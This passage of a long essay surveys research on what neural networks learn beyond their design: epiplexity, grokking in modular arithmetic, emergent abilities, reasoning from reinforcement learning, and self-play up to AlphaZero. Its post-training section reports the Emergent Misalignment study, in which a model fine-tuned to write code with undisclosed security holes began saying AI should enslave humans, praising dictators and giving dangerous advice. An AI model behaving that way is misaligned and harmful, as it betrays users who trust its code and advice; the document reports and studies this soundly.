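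This is good evidence that a computation can produce structure for a limited observer that isn't visible in the rule, and equally good evidence that it may produce none. The three programs are almost the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but only one created much that was worth learning. So even billions of games between networks do not show that the networks had anything to learn from them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked epiplexity over repeated rounds of self-play and found that it fluctuated dramatically instead of rising steadily.

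### What a limited observer learns about the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. If three live cells form a horizontal row, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive, and the row becomes vertical. One step later it is horizontal again.

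Other patterns travel. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears in the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The rules contain nothing about gliders or movement.

Suppose an observer has to predict a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells after 1,000 steps. With enough time, it can apply the rules to every cell at each step, which takes a billion updates but only a very short program. An observer with less time needs another method. If the board contains a single glider far from the edges, it can recognise the glider and move it 250 cells along the diagonal, one cell for every four steps. On a crowded board, it also needs to know about stationary blocks, patterns that oscillate and what happens when any of these collide. Encoding all this knowledge takes a much longer program, so the same board has higher epiplexity for the observer with less time.

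Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing a slower observer with a faster one as the system gets larger. A system is emergent if the difference in epiplexity between the two observers stays bounded for a single step of the rule but grows without limit for many steps at once. This is more precise than calling a phenomenon weakly emergent because it is unexpected. The definition specifies whose expectations count and how much more that observer has to learn. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets it.

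They do offer experimental evidence from rule 54, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly. Others wrote out every fourth row in order, 16 in all, which is close to simulating the automaton. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and epiplexity rose as the researchers allowed more. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

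The researchers infer that the direct networks had learned about gliders and their collisions. This is plausible, because rule 54 produces gliders and a direct network cannot simulate every step. But the measurement shows only how much structure a network contains, so identifying gliders would require looking inside the network. The sudden drop is also unusual, because with text or images Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure.

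### Predicting can be harder than generating

A network can also learn a method that the process behind its training data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery that names the culprit near the end. To predict the name, a reader has to deduce the culprit from the clues. The author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, without ever making that deduction.

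They reproduced this with a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another. Generating a sequence only requires looking up the table. They then hid part of the table from the networks predicting the sequence. A good predictor uses the visible part and estimates the hidden part from the symbols it has seen so far. The networks' final losses matched the best possible result for doing both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the networks saw all of it or none of it, as expected if the networks had to learn two methods instead of one.

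In a harder version, the researchers hid up to five of the 32 starting cells of a rule 30 automaton and ran it for four steps. The networks eventually reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with trying every combination of hidden values (32 for five cells) and discarding those inconsistent with the output.

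These results weaken the common argument that a model trained to imitate people cannot do anything people don't do, because matching a person's output may require abilities the person didn't use to produce it. But this goes beyond the training data only in a limited way, since the sequences contained the evidence the networks needed, and the researchers made inference useful by choosing what to hide.

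### Implied or accessible

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still argue that gliders were in the specification of Life all along, because they follow from its rules. Whether this is right depends on what "in" means. A fact is *implied* by a specification if it follows from it, however much computation it takes to work out. It is *accessible* to an observer who can work it out with the computation available. A self-play network's rules, training program and seed imply everything it learns, but very little of this is accessible to the designers until they run the program.

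Mathematics is a good test of which sense matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (2025) considers all the theorems that Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, would accept. A short program can produce them by checking every possible string of symbols and keeping those that pass, so the collection contains very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. Yet a mathematician with a limited lifetime is much better off with a long textbook of reusable results than with that program. If nothing implied by the axioms counted as new, no theorem proved from them would be a discovery. Turing made much the same point in his reply to Lovelace.

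So the sceptic is right about where the structure comes from, since nothing from outside enters during self-play. But AlphaZero's designers had no practical way to work out its judgement of a chess position beforehand, so it would be odd to say they specified that judgement. People ordinarily use "specify" for what they choose or could at least foresee. In that sense of the word, computation can add what a specification lacks.

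Some structure is new to a learner only because someone withheld the information that explains it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model trained on market crises generated by a simulator. The model sees only the simulator's output, so it has to discover how the simulated crises work. If its developers gave it the simulator's code, the epiplexity of that output could collapse. AlphaZero is a stronger case of computation adding structure, because its designers had all the code and still could not have written down the weights without running it.

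Accessibility also changes with how much computation the observer has, as the sudden drop for rule 54 shows. A faster observer can sometimes calculate from scratch what a slower one has to learn. Finzi and colleagues accept that even the natural world might have a short description, the laws of physics, for an observer who could simulate everything from the bottom up. No observer that could physically exist has that much computation, so in practice natural data contains structure to learn. A learner may still fail to acquire structure that is accessible in principle. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) treats epiplexity as a measure of what is available to an observer, and separately examines what learning in a finite time requires.

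The mathematics proves less than the experiments suggest. The theorem about pseudorandom generators shows that computation can create randomness, not structure, for a limited observer. Finzi and colleagues also prove, again under standard cryptographic assumptions, that datasets with growing epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, and for data a million bits long the logarithm is about 20. They think the length of a program probably places no general limit on the epiplexity of its output, but they have not proved this. The claim that short programs can create a great deal of learnable structure therefore rests mainly on experiments such as the one with rule 54.

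None of this gives interaction a special role. The structure in rule 54 comes from a process that contains no neural networks, and a single program could carry out all the computation in a self-play system. Interaction can, however, direct that computation. When two networks play each other, each one's moves determine which positions the other has to learn about, and as they improve, those positions are more likely to occur in good games. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works better than using the same computation in some other way.

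Epiplexity also doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because a learner could absorb a lot of structure and still need an enormous amount of practice for every new task.

### Whether the structure is useful

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". A network that has learned a great deal about chess openings may have learned nothing useful for medicine.

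Their own test of usefulness used two versions of the same large collection of online chess games, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. By Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, the two versions contain the same information. But working out the final position from the moves is easy, while reconstructing the moves from the final position is hard. The harder order had higher epiplexity. After some further training on each new task, networks trained on either version solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

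*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) tests the link more directly. It constructs a case in which one dataset scores higher on total learned structure, but another better prepares a network for an out-of-distribution (OOD) task, meaning one unlike the training data. The score is a practical stand-in for epiplexity, so the result does not contradict the formal theory, and more structure may still usually help. But the result is evidence against using such a score on its own to explain why a network does well on a new task.

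There is also evidence that more structure often helps. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used epiplexity to choose which kinds of natural data to train a network on. In a separate experiment, one network generated training data for another, and the researchers rewarded the generator when the epiplexity of the learner's data went up. In both cases, higher epiplexity predicted better results on other tasks. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original theory, so replication by another group would make the evidence more convincing.

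*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes the idea furthest by testing whether self-play can replace natural data in the first stage of training. It reports that what the networks learned helped them predict several kinds of natural data not used in that training. The data processing inequality still limits what they could have learned. A network that has never seen English cannot know which words English uses unless its designers built that knowledge in. It more likely carries over a general way of finding patterns, which it can then apply to the text it is given.

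## Inspection of single trained networks: what design, data and chance each decide

A training run depends on the design that people chose, the data, and the random numbers the computer draws along the way. Together these fix the weights, so the network itself contributes nothing further, but researchers can measure the effect of each by changing one, holding the others fixed and inspecting the finished network. Designers can often correct a behavior that came from the data by changing the data, while one that came from the random starting weights may disappear in the next run. People who call networks "grown" tend to group these cases together because nobody wrote either behavior down.

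### A network that adds by going round a circle

Researchers understand a few small networks in great detail. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input format showed that 8 comes after 7.

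The network soon got all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

The method it had learned resembles reading a clock. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours are 90 degrees, so three hours after ten the hand is at 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The network places its 113 numbers around a circle and stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle. It then adds the angles with standard identities such as

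cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The cosine is 1 when the gap is zero and smaller otherwise.

One circle barely separates neighbouring answers. If consecutive numbers sit 1/113 of a turn apart, the right answer scores 1 and the next one up scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, on which consecutive numbers sit 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next one up would score about −2.

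Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. A formula with just the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its outputs.

Nobody had written any trigonometry into the program, and the network correctly answered some 8,900 sums it had not been trained on. It therefore went beyond both its written specification and its training data, though only within one kind of sum. The designers still played a large part by including a penalty on large weights, without which the network only memorised its training sums. The arithmetic also contributed, because numbers that wrap around at 113 fit naturally on a circle.

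The improvement was also less sudden than it looked. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily long before the accuracy jumped. The jump came as the penalty gradually removed the memorised answers.

When the task changes, the learned method changes in an orderly way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that learned to multiply instead of add, and finds that it turns multiplication into addition. If only remainders after division by 7 count, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 equals a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3² and 6 equal to 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. Earlier analysts had thought that networks multiply by a messier method, because they had looked for patterns suited to addition. A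 network may therefore seem inscrutable only because it was analysed with the wrong tool. Circles also appear in a very different architecture. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that receives its numbers as pictures arrives at the same trigonometric identities.

### Clock or pizza

Researchers have disagreed about whether a small change of design leads to a different algorithm for the same addition task. A transformer's attention mechanism calculates how much each position in a text should draw on every other position. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) added an adjustable setting to this mechanism, from 1, where attention worked normally, to 0, where every position drew equally on all the others.

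The networks seemed to use the clock method when the dial was high. When it was low, they used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the pizza, in which the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway points for 12 and 2, for 11 and 3, and for 5 and 9 all lie on the line from 1 to 7. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer. But 4 and 10 also add up to 2, and because they sit opposite each other, their halfway point is the centre, which can't identify the answer because every line passes through it.

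The trained network overcame this weakness by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with all six.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in settings or starting weights can produce qualitatively different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published networks and studied all the neurons tuned to one frequency together, instead of one at a time. In the supposed clock network, the numbers formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network. They also proved that the pure clock shape almost never arises if neurons in the first layer have a certain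 simple form, which networks trained on this task closely follow. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with normal attention were nearly indistinguishable from those with constant attention.

One design choice did visibly change the result. When the designers placed the two numbers' representations side by side instead of adding them, the network formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the torus in the same family as the disc, because flattening it in the right way gives the disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which comes from largely the same group, finds the same abstract algorithm in both kinds of network. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number below 15. Each group of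 neurons narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups identify the correct one.

The newer work makes the algorithm look less like an accident, but whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail one ignores. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in either of the two numbers. The responses were 99% alike in their pizza network and 33% alike in their clock network, a difference that remains whatever one calls the algorithms. They had also found that only about a third of their one-layer networks, and fewer than one in eight of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for storing numbers on circles. In summary, the task supplies the broad plan and the design affects how a network carries it out. Chance probably helps determine which circles a network uses, since Zhong and colleagues suspect that the random starting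 weights favour some of them.

### Convergence outside arithmetic

If networks of different designs end up with similar representations, the data must determine much of what those representations contain. Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the best-known claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of network treated the same items as close neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision networks. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world that the data come from.

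The agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks get higher scores on widely used similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, agreement in overall structure mostly disappeared, though networks still tended to give items the same neighbours. This agreement is weaker than that among the addition networks, as one might expect, because addition has one right answer for every input and text does not.

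### The dispute over emergent abilities

Chance matters more when a network might not learn something at all. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did little better than guessing, while models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

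Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way researchers score the tasks often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to produce a 40-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, it scores about 1.5%, and at 99% it scores about 67%. Gradual improvement on each digit therefore produces a sharp rise in the score.

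This explains some jumps but not all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks with the same size, data and settings but different random seeds fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a measure that varies smoothly.

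As networks got larger, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, but someone who trains only one network of each size can easily mistake this for a leap. If the chance of success is 30% at one size, 50% at the next and 70% at the third, single runs may well fail at the first two sizes and succeed at the third, though nothing special happened there. There was also a real minimum depth, since networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them.

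Zhao and colleagues found the same split in Qwen2.5, a language model that comes in several sizes. They scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the weights and other numbers learned in training), scored close to zero because they did not answer in the right format. With 10% exam questions, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. When the model was three times larger, every copy reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

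Much of that jump came from learning to answer with a letter, which is not a very impressive ability. But the experiment shows that the designers' choices of model size and training data determined how likely a copy was to succeed, while the seed determined which copies did.

### When abilities appear, and what changes inside

Training many large models from scratch is expensive, so evidence about chance in ordinary language models is scarce. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose makers saved copies throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten differently initialised runs of each.

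Baherwani and colleagues' simplest task was to continue a repeated string. After the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 again, the model should predict 9. They counted the ability as having emerged once the right answer became the model's most likely output. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the ability appeared at widely different points in training, and on average earlier in larger models. Three other tasks showed the same pattern, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

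The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the network and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1. For most of training, though, the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump that looks abrupt may have taken up to 1,000 steps.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which can each draw on different parts of the text. Baherwani and colleagues found that before the jump, the important heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one head drew on the immediately preceding symbol and another on the symbol to be copied, and the task needs both.

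To test whether these patterns caused the ability, the researchers ran the later copy of the model, recorded where its heads directed their attention, and imposed those patterns on the earlier copy without changing any of its weights. Imposing the patterns of just 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could evidently do nearly everything the task required except direct its attention to the right place.

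This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and success, but the researchers chose the 16 heads because each raised the probability of the right answer, so some improvement was guaranteed. They also analysed one example of each task at a time. When they compared several examples of string copying in the largest model, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% for random sets. This suggests a partly shared mechanism rather than a single copying module. All the models were small and the abilities elementary, and nobody has shown that more advanced abilities arise in the same way.

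In a second set of experiments, Baherwani and colleagues invented tasks for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. In one, the network was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on a few of the originals. When each new bit depended on eight originals, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. It learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers nudged its attention towards the right positions, which they could do only because they already knew them.

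Designers have more general ways to make a network more likely to learn a task. On this task, more attention heads helped consistently, perhaps because each head gives the network another chance to find the pattern. Extra layers did not help, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed on a version that a single-layer network solved. Another architecture, MLP-Mixer, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on a task based on cellular automata. Data can help too. Models trained briefly on artificial sequences before any English tended to pick up repetition earlier, though not numbered lists. The researchers ran that comparison with only four seeds and warn against reading much into it.

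Wei and colleagues were therefore right that some abilities appear abruptly, but a scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look abrupt, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. Neither claim implies that the abilities come from the network itself. The random seed affects whether and when a network learns a pattern, but the pattern is useful only because the training text contains repetitions, lists and descriptions of people giving things to each other.

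### Post-training, and what it changes by accident

Companies that build chatbots continue to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* that describes how its models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have and explains why. Such documents guide post-training, a later round of training that uses rewards and examples of good answers. Anthropic also uses the constitution to generate training examples.

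This is an unusual kind of specification because the document describes what honesty requires in general, and the developers rely on training to extend a limited number of examples to situations nobody listed. When this works, the model responds to a new case in a way no one wrote down but the designers would recognise as what they wanted.

Training can generalise just as broadly in a direction nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. The trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice. On questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time.

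The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a security class. That copy did not become malicious in general. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change, and it mattered that the original examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside affected models that were associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening the most important pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misbehavior. Most likely, the original training text, which includes many villains, had already taught the model what villains sound like,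 and the insecure code made the model more likely to act like one.

The broad effect is clearly behaviour beyond the written specification, since nobody chose it. However, it resulted from narrow training that people chose and a character that came from the text. It is hard to call the effect self-determined when a few hundred more examples can undo it.

### Reasoning from reward

The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is a stronger candidate for behaviour that designers did not supply. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and training makes them more likely. The program rewarded correct final answers and putting the reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek did not show the model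 examples of good reasoning or reward any particular method. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write much longer solutions and to go back and check its work in them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek's base model sometimes reconsidered its work even before any reinforcement learning.

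In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with dozens or hundreds. The researchers concluded that the training made models better at picking out solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

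How much this takes away depends on how many attempts are allowed. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so training that raises 2% to 60% has added nothing in Yue and colleagues' sense. But someone with an unsolved problem and no answer key cannot tell which of the 100 attempts is right. This is the same difference as between what a specification implies and what a limited observer can access. With unlimited attempts the comparison becomes meaningless, because a base model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability.

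Other researchers dispute the finding itself. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They report that it solved some problems the base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. Short training on familiar mathematics probably does mostly sharpen abilities the model already has, but longer training can apparently add to them, at least on some tasks.

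### A society inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models such as DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, reason better partly because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. If so, reinforcement learning would have produced something like a group inside a single network without anyone designing it.

The study collected reasoning on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects from two models trained to reason, R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four ordinary chatbots. For each reasoning model, one of the chatbots was a counterpart built from the same base model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four behaviours in the texts: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a new perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. After allowing for the length of the text,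 R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger. The ordinary chatbots rarely showed these behaviours, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion. R1 showed them more often on harder problems.

Gemini then estimated how many voices each text contained and assigned each one a personality and a field of expertise. It found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions, and seven when R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The voices within R1's and QwQ's texts varied more than those within ordinary chatbots' texts, especially in how agreeable and anxious they seemed.

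These counts depend heavily on definitions. Phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" count as conflict between perspectives, but a person working alone says the same thing when they notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on 1,196 transcripts of public debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of a single person who keeps changing their mind.

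In the steering experiment, which doesn't depend on counting voices, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model trained to imitate R1. A tool broke the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, patterns that each tend to go with some recognisable kind of text. They chose a feature that is active, mostly in conversations, on words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. Then they strengthened or weakened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

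Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model's reasoning also contained more questions, more changes of perspective and about six more checks of its results per puzzle. Kim and colleagues tried random features for comparison, and accuracy was about four percentage points higher with those associated with conversation than with the others, a real difference but a small one compared with the 28-point gain from the feature they had picked.

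So the feature affects performance, but it may do so by prompting the model to stop and check, which is most of what a player needs in a game of trial and error. Kim and colleagues estimated that checking and similar habits accounted for less than a quarter of the total effect, though that estimate relies on Gemini's counts of the habits and on a statistical model of how they relate. Weakening the feature lowered the model's score by only about three points, so the unsteered model cannot have relied on it much.

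The training experiments by Kim and colleagues bear most directly on what designers specify. The researchers rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, only for correct Countdown answers and correct format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58% in 250 steps. Its reasoning also came to contain more self-questioning and self-contradiction, though neither was rewarded. By step 120, Gemini identified two characters in the reasoning, who referred to themselves as "we". But shifts of perspective became less common after about step 160, while accuracy was still improving, and reconciliation of conflicting views hardly increased.

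The researchers also trained models on different examples before the reinforcement learning. One group was trained on written dialogues between two, three or four characters solving Countdown puzzles, and another on a single voice solving the same puzzles. After 40 steps, the dialogue-trained models reached about 38% accuracy and the single-voice models 28%. With a different base model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped models learn faster to tell true political headlines from invented ones. However, Qwen without any examples eventually caught up with the version trained on dialogues.

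Both groups trained on the same problems and correct answers, so Kim and colleagues credit the conversational structure. But in the sample they give, the characters make a mistake, notice it and recalculate, while the single voice goes straight to the solution and checks it once. The dialogues therefore also give a model examples of how to recover from a mistake. Showing that several voices matter would require a third group trained on a single voice that makes and corrects the same mistakes.

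The conversational style also has an obvious source: base models learn from enormous amounts of human text, much of it people arguing, asking and answering. Reinforcement learning could produce the style just by making this existing way of writing more common, since it led to more correct answers. The result is still interesting because the designers did not ask for it, and it fits Yue and colleagues' view that such training selects from what the base model can already do.

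Kim and colleagues use the word "society" but decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. They note that some theories of human thought blur this distinction. For a neural network, part of the distinction is clear. The same weights produce every voice, and each voice has access to everything the others have written. None has private information or a memory of its own, and none can learn from the others during the exchange as two networks in training can. "Society" fairly describes how the text reads, and it led to a useful experiment. But only one network is involved in the exchange, so its success is not evidence about what separate networks gain by interacting.

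## Training experiments: networks that learn from each other

Networks that train together can learn from each other, unlike the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such training to produce behaviour they could not describe in advance, and are now trying it with language models.

### A curriculum that nobody writes

Suppose two networks learn chess by playing each other, and at first both leave pieces where the other can take them. One happens to capture such pieces and wins, so training makes captures more likely. Its opponent now loses games by leaving pieces undefended, a mistake that previously went unpunished, so training pushes it to defend them. Simple captures then stop working, and the first network gains only from something harder, such as attacking two pieces at once. The rules, loss function and training program haven't changed, but each network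 now faces a harder task, which nobody wrote. Researchers call a sequence of challenges that arises this way an autocurriculum.

An autocurriculum also keeps the difficulty at a useful level. A beginner that plays only against a grandmaster loses whatever it tries, so training has no wins to reinforce. If it plays a copy of itself instead, it wins about as often as it loses.

Nothing guarantees progress, though. For example, two learners, A and B, might play rock-paper-scissors for one point a game. A player "favours" a move if it plays that move 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. Against a player that favours rock, paper wins 60% of games and loses 20%, for an average of +0.4 points. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4. A player that favours paper therefore earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.16 points a game. A starts by playing all three moves equally often, B starts by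 favouring rock, and they take turns to learn.

| Round | Learner | Opponent favours | Learner now favours | Winnings before | Winnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | rock | paper | 0 | +0.16 |
| 2 | B | paper | scissors | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| 3 | A | scissors | rock | −0.16 | +0.16 |

After three rounds, A favours rock, just as B did at the start, and the cycle could repeat forever. Every round raised the learner's winnings, so a graph of rewards would look like improvement. But A has got worse, because nobody can exploit a player that mixes the three moves equally and anyone can exploit one that favours rock.

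Designers can stop this cycling by making each learner play earlier versions of its opponent as well as the latest one. A learner facing an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors players has no reason to favour any one move. Chess is less prone to cycling because a player that beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too. Whether an autocurriculum produces better players therefore depends on the game and on how people choose the opponents.

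### AlphaZero

AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known success of self-play. Its designers gave it the rules of the game, so it could list the legal moves and tell when a game was over. They set the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The designers also wrote a search procedure. In each position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses both to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The network therefore learns from a slightly stronger version of itself, one that uses extra computation to search.

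In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. Critics objected to the conditions, which gave Stockfish a fixed minute for each move. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The hardware was not comparable, because AlphaZero ran on chips built for neural networks, but AlphaZero evidently needed to examine far fewer positions to choose a good move.

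The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that such a system could be both general and strong. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, even though its designers had specified less about Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not exploit the symmetries of the board. The designers still trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not have learned a move or a goal outside the rules of chess, however much it played.

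### Testing AlphaZero's ideas on grandmasters

AlphaZero had no human games to copy, but it could still have rediscovered what people already knew. In one published win against Stockfish, it sacrificed a pawn in the opening with 7. d5. Grandmasters had played this sacrifice decades earlier, and it is named after one of them, Lev Polugaevsky.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on other positions.

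This is a clever test because it could have failed in two ways. Players who already knew the concepts would have had little to learn, and concepts they couldn't grasp would not have helped them with new positions. However, four people is a very small sample, and practising on unusual puzzles might have helped them even without AlphaZero's answers. A comparison group that practised without seeing the answers would show whether it did. Schut and colleagues conclude only that AlphaZero "may" encode knowledge beyond what people have, and that people can learn it. The result is still good evidence that self-play can do more than rediscover human chess.

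### Hide-and-seek

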